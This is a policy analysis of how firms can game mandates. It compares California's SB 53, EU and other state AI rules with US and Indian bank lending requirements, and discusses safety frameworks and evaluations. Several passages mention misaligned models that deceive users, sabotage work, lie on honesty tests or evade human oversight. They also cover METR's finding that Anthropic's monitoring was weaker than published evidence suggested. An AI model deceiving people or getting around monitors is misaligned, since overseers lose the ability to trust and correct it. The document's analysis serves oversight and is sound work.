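Before any of these laws applied, developers used labels in a similar way to interpret their own voluntary promises. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, saying the release was experimental, and published one about three weeks later. The following month OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would have no separate system card because it was not a frontier model.

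SB 53 makes it less useful to label a model as non-frontier or a release as experimental. Whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on its training compute, not on its developer's opinion of it. Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment even if the developer calls the release experimental, unless the primary purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception plainly covers a preview for fifty hired testers but should not cover one for a million paying customers, though a developer could point out that it learns from how they use the model.

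A developer can avoid deployment, and so owe no transparency report, by keeping a model inside the company. It then gives up the revenue from selling the model, which for most products is a large loss. The loss is smaller if the model is worth more to its owner as a researcher or programmer than as a product, and in that case the company may keep it internal for reasons unrelated to the law.

California's law partly covers models that a developer uses only internally. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. But the public can read only the developer's transparency reports, not the quarterly summaries it sends to the state. In Europe, a preamble to the AI Act treats a company's own model as on the market once the company builds it into a product. The preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes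 that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to write the code for its next commercial one could argue that this use was not essential to the product. No developer is known to have held back a model to escape either law.

### Modifying another company's model

Many firms adapt a model that someone else trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out the original figure and the original model has systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold.

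For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold is 10^25. A firm could stop just short of it, but would give up whatever the extra training would have added. Three unrelated firms could also modify the model in turn, each adding 30% to the computing used so far, without any of them crossing the threshold. The final model would have taken 2.2 times the original computing. A single provider could not do this through contractors, because under the guidelines later work on its behalf counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission also calls the one-third figure indicative, so it can depart from it.

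Firms probably don't need such manoeuvres, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the computing that built it, far below the threshold. The rule therefore misses light retraining that can be harmful, while covering heavy retraining that may be harmless. California's definition has a similar gap. It depends on how much computing the developer itself used, which excludes most firms that adapt someone else's model. The original developer keeps its duties in both places, but it may have no control over adapted copies once it has published the weights.

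### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

OpenAI's dispute began with a definition in its own Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but was taking the precaution because it could not rule this out.

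The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards at that level against a misaligned model, which might deceive its users or sabotage work. OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place, so in the group's view the company had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cybersecurity capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy. The tests were proxies because OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

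OpenAI's reading is possible, and the company explained it in the system card, whereas ICICI's reading of the farm-loan rules became public only after an inspection. But explaining a reading on the day of release is weaker than settling it beforehand, because by then the company knew which reading would let it release the model on time. OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently, assuming the higher level when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability but not when it was unsure about the model's autonomy.

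The Reserve Bank of India writes the definition of a farm loan and can order the charge, so a bank that disagrees with it about the meaning loses the dispute. In California, the developer writes the definition and interprets it first. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company had misread its own words, for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The developer can also rewrite an awkward passage if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

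## Purchased loans and year-end lending

A bank can also meet a mandate with loans that fit the definition exactly but that borrowers would have received anyway. Such loans lack additionality. An activity is additional if it would not have happened without the rule, so

*additional lending = lending with the rule − lending without it*

An inspector can see from a loan file who borrowed and why, but not what the borrower would have done otherwise. Researchers have to estimate that, usually by finding similar borrowers whom the rule does not cover.

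Suppose a lender makes 100 mortgages a year in a poor neighbourhood and sells them all to a national agency. A bank that needs such loans for its lending record buys 30 of them and sells them to the agency two months later. The bank can truthfully report 30 mortgages in the neighbourhood, even though the total number made there is still 100.

### Why US banks can count loans they buy

Under the US Community Reinvestment Act, examiners assess a large bank's lending separately from its investments and services. Lending generally makes up half of the overall rating, according to *Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* (2026), a proposal from the OCC and FDIC, two of the three federal bank regulators. For mortgages, examiners look at the share that goes to low- and moderate-income borrowers or neighbourhoods in the bank's assessment areas (the places around its branches). A borrower or neighbourhood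 qualifies if its income is below 80% of the median family income in the surrounding area.

Since 1995, banks have been able to count mortgages they buy from other lenders as fully as those they make. The argument for this is that lenders who can easily sell their mortgages can lend the money again. Independent mortgage companies, which do about half of US mortgage business, usually have too little capital to keep their loans, so an extra buyer could let them lend more.

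In 2001 regulators asked whether loans a bank buys should count for less than loans it makes. Consumer groups said yes, because making a loan takes more work and a bank might buy loans only to improve its rating. The industry replied that equal treatment made credit more available. Regulators kept equal treatment, although nobody had measured its effect on lending.

### Neighbourhoods on either side of the line

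In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Does Giving CRA Credit for Loan Purchases Increase Mortgage Credit*, Brevoort (2022) measured the effect on lending using regression discontinuity. A neighbourhood counts towards a bank's record if its income is below 80% of the area's median, but neighbourhoods at 79% and 81% are otherwise much alike. Lending normally changes gradually as income rises, so a jump at exactly 80% is probably caused by the rule. Brevoort fitted a separate trend on each side of the cutoff and measured the gap between them at 80%.

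The method fails if anything else changes at the same cutoff. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, have their own targets for low-income areas, also with an 80% cutoff. In some years both programmes used the same income data, so they covered nearly the same neighbourhoods. Brevoort therefore used only 2013–16 and 2018–20, when the two cutoffs did not coincide.

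The data came from the public records that lenders must file on the mortgages they make and buy. Brevoort kept only first mortgages, for purchase or refinancing, on single-family homes in metropolitan areas. Because borrowers and neighbourhoods qualify separately, Brevoort could look for a jump in four places.

| What crosses the 80% line | Purchased share, all lenders (percentage points) | Purchased share, banks in their assessment areas | New loans, all lenders (number a year) |
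|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood, for better-off borrowers | +1.16 | +2.72 | +0.16 (not significant) |
| Neighbourhood, for lower-income borrowers | +0.45 | +1.53 | +0.60 (not significant) |
| Borrower, in better-off neighbourhoods | +0.22 | +0.71 | −2.14 |
| Borrower, in lower-income neighbourhoods | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.32 (not significant) | −0.79 |

The purchased share is purchases as a percentage of all mortgages that lenders made or bought. New loans are measured per neighbourhood in the top two rows, and per $1,000 step of borrower income in each metropolitan area in the other rows. The two declines in new loans are weak results, and a simpler version of the model did not reproduce them.

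Banks bought more qualifying loans, but only inside their assessment areas, where the rule gives them a reason to buy. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the increase. The largest increase, about a tenth, was in purchases of loans to better-off households in poorer neighbourhoods, which count in full under the rule even though the borrowers do not have low incomes.

New lending did not rise detectably at any of the four lines, but a small increase is still possible. In the neighbourhoods near the line, lenders made about 56 loans a year to better-off borrowers, and the jump in purchases amounts to just under one extra purchase. The estimate for new loans has a margin of error of more than two loans either way, so judging by loan counts alone, each extra purchase could have led to one new mortgage. Interest rates provide some further evidence against an increase, since they did not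 fall at the line as they might have if lenders had been competing to make more loans for banks to buy.

### Where the extra loans came from

The better evidence suggests that the banks bought loans that would otherwise have gone to government-sponsored buyers. Lenders kept about the same share of their mortgages on either side of the line, so the banks were not buying loans that lenders would otherwise have held. At the line with the largest jump in purchases, the share of sold mortgages that went straight from the lender to a government-sponsored buyer fell by 0.75 percentage points. Among mortgages that a first buyer resold, the share going to government-sponsored buyers fell by about four points. (Brevoort includes Ginnie Mae in this category, though it guarantees securities backed by government-insured mortgages.) A rough calculation in the paper gives 3,446 diverted sales, enough to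 account for an estimated 2,816 extra purchases.

The diversion was also temporary. Brevoort checked a second database, a sample of one in twenty US mortgages that records when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac acquired each loan. The share they eventually acquired showed no detectable change at the line. Of the loans they did acquire, the share acquired within 60 days of the borrower taking out the mortgage fell by 2.1 percentage points, but the share acquired within 120 days was unchanged. Banks had bought loans that were going to be sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac anyway, and held them for a few months at most.

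Counting purchased loans helped the banks more than the neighbourhoods. It raised the average bank's share of lending in qualifying neighbourhoods by only about half a percentage point, but some banks that bought on a large scale gained ten points or more. Almost all of these banks made a well-below-average share of such loans themselves, so the rule was most useful to the banks it was supposed to push hardest.

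Brevoort found much the same pattern at the neighbourhood lines in 2004–09, when private investors were buying far more mortgages, so the result does not depend on the unusual market after the financial crisis. The method only covers areas near the 80% line, so it cannot test whether purchases increased lending in much poorer places. Brevoort doubts that they did, because the government-sponsored companies already buy sound loans there and banks have little reason to take the riskier ones. The argument for counting purchases is stronger where a lender has no other ready buyer. That may be true of some small-business loans, but the study did not cover them.

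It also does not show what banks would do if purchases stopped counting. They might work harder to find borrowers, in which case the present rule reduces lending in poor neighbourhoods, or they might accept a lower rating.

### Selling the same loan again

Critics of the rule also feared churning, in which banks repeatedly sell the same loans among themselves so that each can count them. Suppose one bank makes a $200,000 mortgage and sells it to a second, which sells it to a third. Together the three can report $600,000 of qualifying loans from a single $200,000 mortgage.

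The public mortgage records that Brevoort used do not follow a loan from one owner to the next, so the paper looks for churning indirectly. Most of the delayed loans reached Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac within four months, which leaves little time for several banks to buy and resell them. Brevoort concludes that churning can explain only a small part of the extra purchases. However, the timing data exclude government-insured mortgages, which banks also bought more of at the line, so churning in that part of the market remains untested.

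A loan can also start to qualify before it is sold, because examiners judge a purchased loan by the income limit in the year of purchase. In Brevoort's example, a borrower in Washington, DC with an income of $93,000 was above the 2019 limit of $91,760, so the original lender could not count the loan as one to a lower-income borrower. By 2020 the limit had risen to $94,960, so a bank that bought the loan that year could count it. Banks do not seem to have made much use of this. Their purchases jumped more sharply at the previous year's limit than at the current one, which suggests they mostly chose loans that had qualified from the start.

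### What US regulators propose now

The two regulators' 2026 proposal would keep the lending test for large banks. *Here We Go Again* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, does not list a lower weight for purchased loans among the key changes. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, so the banks it supervises would stay under the 1995 rules, which still apply to all banks. Comments closed on 13 October, and Mayer Brown thought a final rule was unlikely this year.

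Some banks might still buy fewer mortgages as a side effect, because examiners would look only at a bank's major product lines. Under one version, these would be its two largest kinds of retail lending, so a bank that lends mainly to small firms and farms would gain little on this test from buying mortgages.

The agencies are more alert to repeated counting in community development loans, which finance projects such as affordable housing. The OCC and FDIC propose to give banks credit for older community development loans that remain on their books, to encourage longer-term lending. They ask whether a loan that a bank renews several times should count only once per examination period. They also ask whether to check the books at the end of each year or only at the end of the period. If they check only at the end of the period, a bank could reduce its holdings between checks.

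### Lending before the deadline

Indian banks have had a deadline of this kind every 31 March. Ramakumar and Chavan reproduce monthly figures from the 2010 task force on farm credit. Commercial banks paid out 46.2% of their 2008–09 farm credit between January and March, including 23.4% in March alone. If they had spread it evenly over the year, each month's share would have been 8.3%. They paid out 11.7% in June and July combined, when farmers sow the monsoon crop, and 1.2% in April.

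The task force called the March figure "a matter of serious concern" because little farming depends on that month. It suggested that banks might have made large loans to institutions in those months, or that branches in cities such as Delhi and Chandigarh had booked big loans as agricultural. It also suspected banks of window-dressing, or timing their business to meet government targets for credit, deposits and loan recovery. The monthly totals don't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be, since a bank that is short of its target in March has a reason to look for large loans it can call agricultural.

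Even a genuine loan made in March helps a farmer who needs seed in June less than a June loan would, and it doesn't help if the farmer must repay it by then.

### Four dates instead of one

The Reserve Bank of India responded to this problem by measuring lending more often. Its *Revised guidelines on lending to Priority Sector for Primary (Urban) Co-operative Banks* (2018) replaced a single reading on 31 March with the average of four quarter-end readings, starting in 2019–20. Commercial banks now follow the same method.

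Take an invented bank that meets its target only in March, with amounts in billions of rupees.

| Quarter-end | Target | Qualifying loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 400 | 340 | −60 |
| September | 400 | 340 | −60 |
| December | 400 | 340 | −60 |
| March | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Average | 400 | 355 | −45 |

The bank meets the old test but falls ₹45 billion short on the new one. It could still wait until March to catch up, but it would then have to increase its qualifying loans by ₹240 billion instead of ₹60 billion, to a total of ₹580 billion.

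In one of the RBI's examples, a bank is ₹95 billion over its lending target in December and ₹32 billion short in March, but it has an average surplus of ₹20 billion for the year. Using the average seems right if the purpose is to keep credit flowing all year.

The Reserve Bank's averaging reduces the weight of loans that disappear soon after the deadline, but it does not make a bank lend at sowing time. The average covers loans outstanding on each of four dates, whereas the task force's figures show when banks paid the money out. A twelve-month loan made in March and renewed each year therefore counts on all four dates. A bank could also arrange its short loans around four dates instead of one.

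Whether the March peak has shrunk is unknown, because Ramakumar and Chavan's monthly figures cover only 2008–09, well before the change. A fair test would need the same series for later years. Even a smaller March peak would not show that farmers had gained, since banks could have moved the lending to the last weeks of June, September and December and still be following the regulator's calendar. A larger share of lending in the sowing months would be better evidence.

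### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

A mandate works if firms produce more of what lawmakers wanted than they would have without it. Lawmakers wanted the US rule to produce new mortgages, so even an accurate count of loan purchases can't show whether it worked. The goal for Indian farm credit includes lending at the right time of year, which an annual total doesn't measure.

The same comparison applies to AI laws. California's transparency reports add only the information that developers would not have published in model cards without the law. A safety test that a developer would have run anyway is useful, but it is not an effect of the law.

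Measuring the difference will be harder than it was for mortgages. In principle, one could compare developers just above and just below California's thresholds for training compute and revenue, as Brevoort did with neighbourhoods around an income line. But Brevoort had more than 220,000 yearly observations of neighbourhoods, and only a handful of companies train models near the compute threshold. It is more practical to compare each developer's practices before and after the law took effect, which requires a good record of what it did before.

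## Safety reports and frameworks that developers write themselves

AI developers wrote most of the documents in that record themselves, and the American state laws rely on them. In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer writes the safety framework that binds it and reports on its own models and incidents.

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if it is, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The text of California's act, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum. The legislature knew this, since the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), says that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic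 risks and that the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose. A similar lending law would let each bank set its own quota and would fine the bank only for missing it.

### How a weak framework weakens the reports

Suppose one developer promises to run five named tests before every release and to hold back any model that fails one, while another promises to carry out appropriate evaluations and take proportionate measures. Both have probably met the duty to write a framework, because both have described their approach. If the first developer skips a test, it has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million, but the second can skip the same test without breaking its own. Because the law penalizes developers for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, the vague framework is cheaper even if the two companies do identical work.

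A developer that has made precise promises can also weaken them without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act does not define what counts as a good justification. On a literal reading, the developer could relax a rule and release a model under it weeks before publishing the change. That would be risky, because the old framework would still be on its website and the act bans misleading statements about compliance.

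In its transparency report, a developer has to summarise only the assessments it conducted under its own framework, so a company that promised two tests has only two to summarise. It may publish the report when it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release. A report three weeks late, like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would now break the law if the release counted as a deployment. But, as with a skipped evaluation, the fine might cost a developer less than delaying the release.

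Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have to publish only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that published no report would face no fine under the act.

Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This description does not tell readers whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, addressed this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the redactions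 left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. State law requires no such statement about a developer's own report.

Even an unredacted summary can leave out a lot. A developer could write that a model stayed below a danger threshold without publishing the questions, the number of attempts or the version it tested. An earlier version of California's bill would have made developers publish their assessments of risks from internal use, but legislators kept only the confidential summaries that go to the state. The duty to send these summaries covers "any assessment", so a developer that did none in a quarter would have nothing to send, though it would have to reconcile that with its framework.

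New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois act tighten some of this wording.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics | Same wording as California |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts |
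| Risk summaries in transparency reports | No set format | No set format | Machine-readable |

New York's regulator can also consider further reporting and publication requirements. If the first reports contain too little information, it could ask for more without new legislation. California's act gives its emergency office no comparable power.

### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many wrote antidiscrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they signal compliance whether or not they reduce discrimination.

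In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to accept the mere presence of employers' compliance structures as evidence of compliance, without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to define the law that bound them.

In frontier AI, this process began before there was a law. Developers invented safety frameworks, and California's legislature then declared in SB 53 that publishing them was already "an industry best practice". The think tank CSIS compared state and international rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that bills mirroring industry practice had passed, while the most burdensome ones had failed. The industry's practice may be good, but a judge deciding whether a framework was adequate would have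 little to compare it with except other developers' frameworks.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish two ways a policy can fail. A firm may adopt a policy and not carry it out, which they call a gap between policy and practice, or it may carry the policy out faithfully but get no closer to the goal, which they call a gap between means and ends. They draw partly on Westphal and Zajac's 1994 study of 570 of the largest US corporations, which found that a substantial number had adopted long-term incentive plans for executives but made little or no use of them.

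Bromley and Powell argue that as outside pressure forces firms to carry out policies they once left on paper, a gap between what firms do and what it is meant to achieve becomes more common. SB 53 applies this pressure, because a developer can be liable for not running a test it promised. But a developer that runs the promised test has complied even if the test is useless.

### Frameworks before and after SB 53

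Most leading developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve frameworks. The law could therefore add few new ones among these companies. To have any effect on them, it would have to change what the frameworks contain or whether developers follow them.

According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a tracker that grades companies on the safety promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. These grades depend on the graders' criteria, and a company that tests well but publishes little will score badly.

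A fair test of SB 53 would score the same companies' documents from before and after January 2026 on the same criteria. Nobody appears to have published one, but individual cases give some idea of what to look for.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the company had published a number, outsiders could see the conflict at once. Under SB 53 a breach of such a limit could also bring a fine, which helps to enforce the limits developers publish but gives them a reason to publish fewer numerical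 ones.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's handling of its own promises is the closest thing to evidence that developers respond in this way. It first published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it released a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

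Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and objects that it defines levels of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. That is a campaigner's reading, and Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since a company may want to try out promises that it isn't ready to be fined for breaking. But the arrangement has the effect the cost model predicts. Anthropic can be fined for breaking its compliance framework, but it treats the document containing its more ambitious promises as voluntary.

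On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best known of those promises, its commitment to pause unilaterally, in version 3.0 of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post that day. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. The federal government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some safeguards for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security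 against state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of keeping the commitments but defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. That would have been harder for outsiders to notice than an announced retreat, and it would have been symbolic compliance in Edelman's sense.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the earlier policy had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were not yet capable enough to trigger the rules. When a finding of danger would stop the company while its rivals carried on, the easiest way to comply was not to make that finding. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic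 had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and instead offered more information about its conduct. It set itself public goals that it will grade but does not treat as hard commitments. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

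Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not let such commitments be "abandoned quietly". Anthropic made its own change openly, publishing the new text and a justification at once. But if the pause had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required only that Anthropic publish these within 30 days, not that it keep the commitment.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The number of versions doesn't show whether the later changes weakened or strengthened the policy, but anyone checking the company's conduct has to work out which version applied at the time.

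### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The risk reports go well beyond the summaries that state law requires. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic also let METR see material that it withheld from the public, so METR could compare the published account with some of the evidence behind it.

In the February edition of its risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's first objection to a risk report came in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in the ways an updated review anticipated. If Anthropic made those revisions, outside criticism improved a document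 that the developer had written about itself.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. It based this mainly on its view that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

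METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is the best available evidence that a detailed, voluntary and apparently honest report can still give outsiders too favourable a picture. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing how a monitor fails could help someone defeat it. The conclusion was probably right, but it rested on the models' limits and will stop being true as they improve. Safety would then depend on the monitoring, which people who read only the public report had less reason to doubt.

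METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had published it and had also shown METR some unpublished material. A developer that published only the summaries California requires would have given METR much less to criticise, so the criticism does not show that Anthropic's reports are worse than its competitors'.

### Why let developers write the rules

Anthropic's experience with biology tests is a good argument against writing tests into a statute. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If a legislature had mandated the quick biology tests in 2023, developers would now have to run largely inconclusive tests by law. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that SB 53 may benefit from not being prescriptive because the technology is changing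 too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

Self-written rules have also changed what at least one developer does. Anthropic says its policy prompted it to build classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated those safeguards in May 2025, before SB 53 became law. This is the company's own account, and it might have built them anyway, but the policy gave staff a deadline and a standard to meet.

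A published promise is also easier to enforce than a general duty of care. A state can prove a breach of a framework just by showing that the developer promised a test and did not run it. To prove negligence, it would have to persuade a court that a competent developer would have run that test. This advantage depends on the promise being specific, so developers' incentive to write vaguely can make frameworks harder to enforce.

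Gallagher prefers the approach used in financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Such a board would face the same immature science, so it could not just declare how much biological knowledge is too much. But deciding what a report should contain takes less science. The board could require developers to state which version of a model they tested, how many attempts they made and what they left out, without deciding what result counts as safe.

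### What stops a developer from weakening its promises

The duty to justify changes works through publicity. Journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the new dated text with the old one, which makes it more embarrassing for a developer to weaken its commitments. The duty has no effect on a developer that is willing to be embarrassed, or on one whose first framework promised so little that it has no need to weaken it.

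The ban on false statements covers any materially false or misleading statement by a frontier developer about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so it could apply to a voluntary policy or a blog post as well as the compliance framework. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. While narrowing the bill, legislators added an exception for statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

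This ban may not cover a claim that is true but poorly supported. In its October review, METR thought that Anthropic's conclusion was probably true but that the evidence for it was inadequate. If a developer sincerely believes such a claim, a prosecutor would have to argue that it was misleading or unreasonable rather than false. A developer would be more exposed to prosecution if it overstated its confidence than if it admitted its doubts.

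Employees can see what a summary leaves out. Large developers in California must give staff who handle serious safety risks an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to the developer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. But legislators removed contractors from these protections, and a contractor may know as much about a test as the staff do.

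Illinois may protect a wider range of disclosures. According to METR's comparison of the frontier AI laws, the act's amendment to the state's general whistleblower law does not say who must receive the report, so it may cover an employee who goes to the press.

California protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger even when the developer has broken no rule. An employee could therefore warn the attorney general that a vague framework had left such a danger in place, even though the company had followed it fully. The law would protect the employee, but the attorney general would have no breach of the framework to penalise.

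## Evaluations that can be passed without making a model safer

An attorney general can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised by comparing its framework with its records. It is harder to tell whether a good result means the model is safe, because a developer can often improve the result without changing how the model behaves in use.

Developers run two main kinds of evaluation. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon, so the developer hopes for a low score. A behaviour test puts the model in a situation where it could misbehave and counts how often it does. A model passes either test if the result lets the developer treat the risk as acceptable.

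### What the rules require

California's act names no tests, so a developer has to run a particular test only if its own framework calls for it. The act's text on AGORA requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. New York and Illinois use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

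*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind this design. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own practices and lets public bodies verify their claims. The report adds that the state needs a stronger supply of evaluation and assessment.

Europe's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details.

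| | US state acts | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the developer identifies |
| Effort | What the framework promises | At least state-of-the-art methods that match what likely misusers could get out of the model |
| Version | What the framework promises | All versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced and those with the fewest safeguards |
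| Timing | Summary of results due by release | Full assessment before release and before some later changes; lighter tests in between |
| After a bad result | What the framework promises | No going ahead until the risk is acceptable |

The code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a developer cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its rivals use it. Test results must also be accurate, reproducible and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

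A developer meets a duty to test by running the test and reporting the result, however bad, but under a duty to pass it cannot release the model until the result is good enough. The American acts impose a duty to pass only if the developer writes one into its framework, whereas the European code imposes one on every signatory.

Even in Europe, the developer sets the pass mark. It must define measurable risk levels, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin and justify its choices to the Commission's AI Office. If it sets the mark too low, officials have to argue that the justification is inadequate.

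Requiring developers to pass a test gives them a stronger reason both to make the model safer and to make the test easier. If making the test easier costs less than making the model safer, the cost model predicts that a developer who cares only about cost will make the test easier.

### Choosing easy tests

The easiest way for a developer to pass a test for dangerous capabilities is to set very hard tasks. A model that cannot plan a whole attack unaided might still help a person with each step, but if the test covers only the whole plan, the model would fail it and appear safe. For a behaviour test, a developer could pick situations that its model already handles well. No developer is known to have chosen tests for these reasons.

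A test can also be easy to pass because it measures the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined the results of dozens of language models on tests of general ability into one capability score per model, then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, including a widely used test of truthfulness, so a developer could report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

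That study covered models that are now old, and researchers have since designed tests to avoid the problem. One is MASK, an honesty test that Ren and others released in 2025. It first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts this under pressure, which separates lying from ignorance. Larger models gave more accurate answers on it but were not more honest. At least one developer, xAI, has tied a release limit on lying to MASK, which a model cannot pass through greater ability alone.

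This can happen without anyone intending it. A team may use a familiar benchmark because it costs little to run and allows comparison with earlier models, without checking whether it still measures safety.

### Testing with little effort

Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, access to tools, more computing time or extra training. Without it, evaluators may underestimate the model's abilities, as the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains.

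The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, then

*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 23% of five-attempt trials and 92% of fifty-attempt trials. A criminal with a subscription could make fifty attempts. If the developer's danger threshold is 20%, the model passes when evaluators allow one attempt and fails when they allow five.

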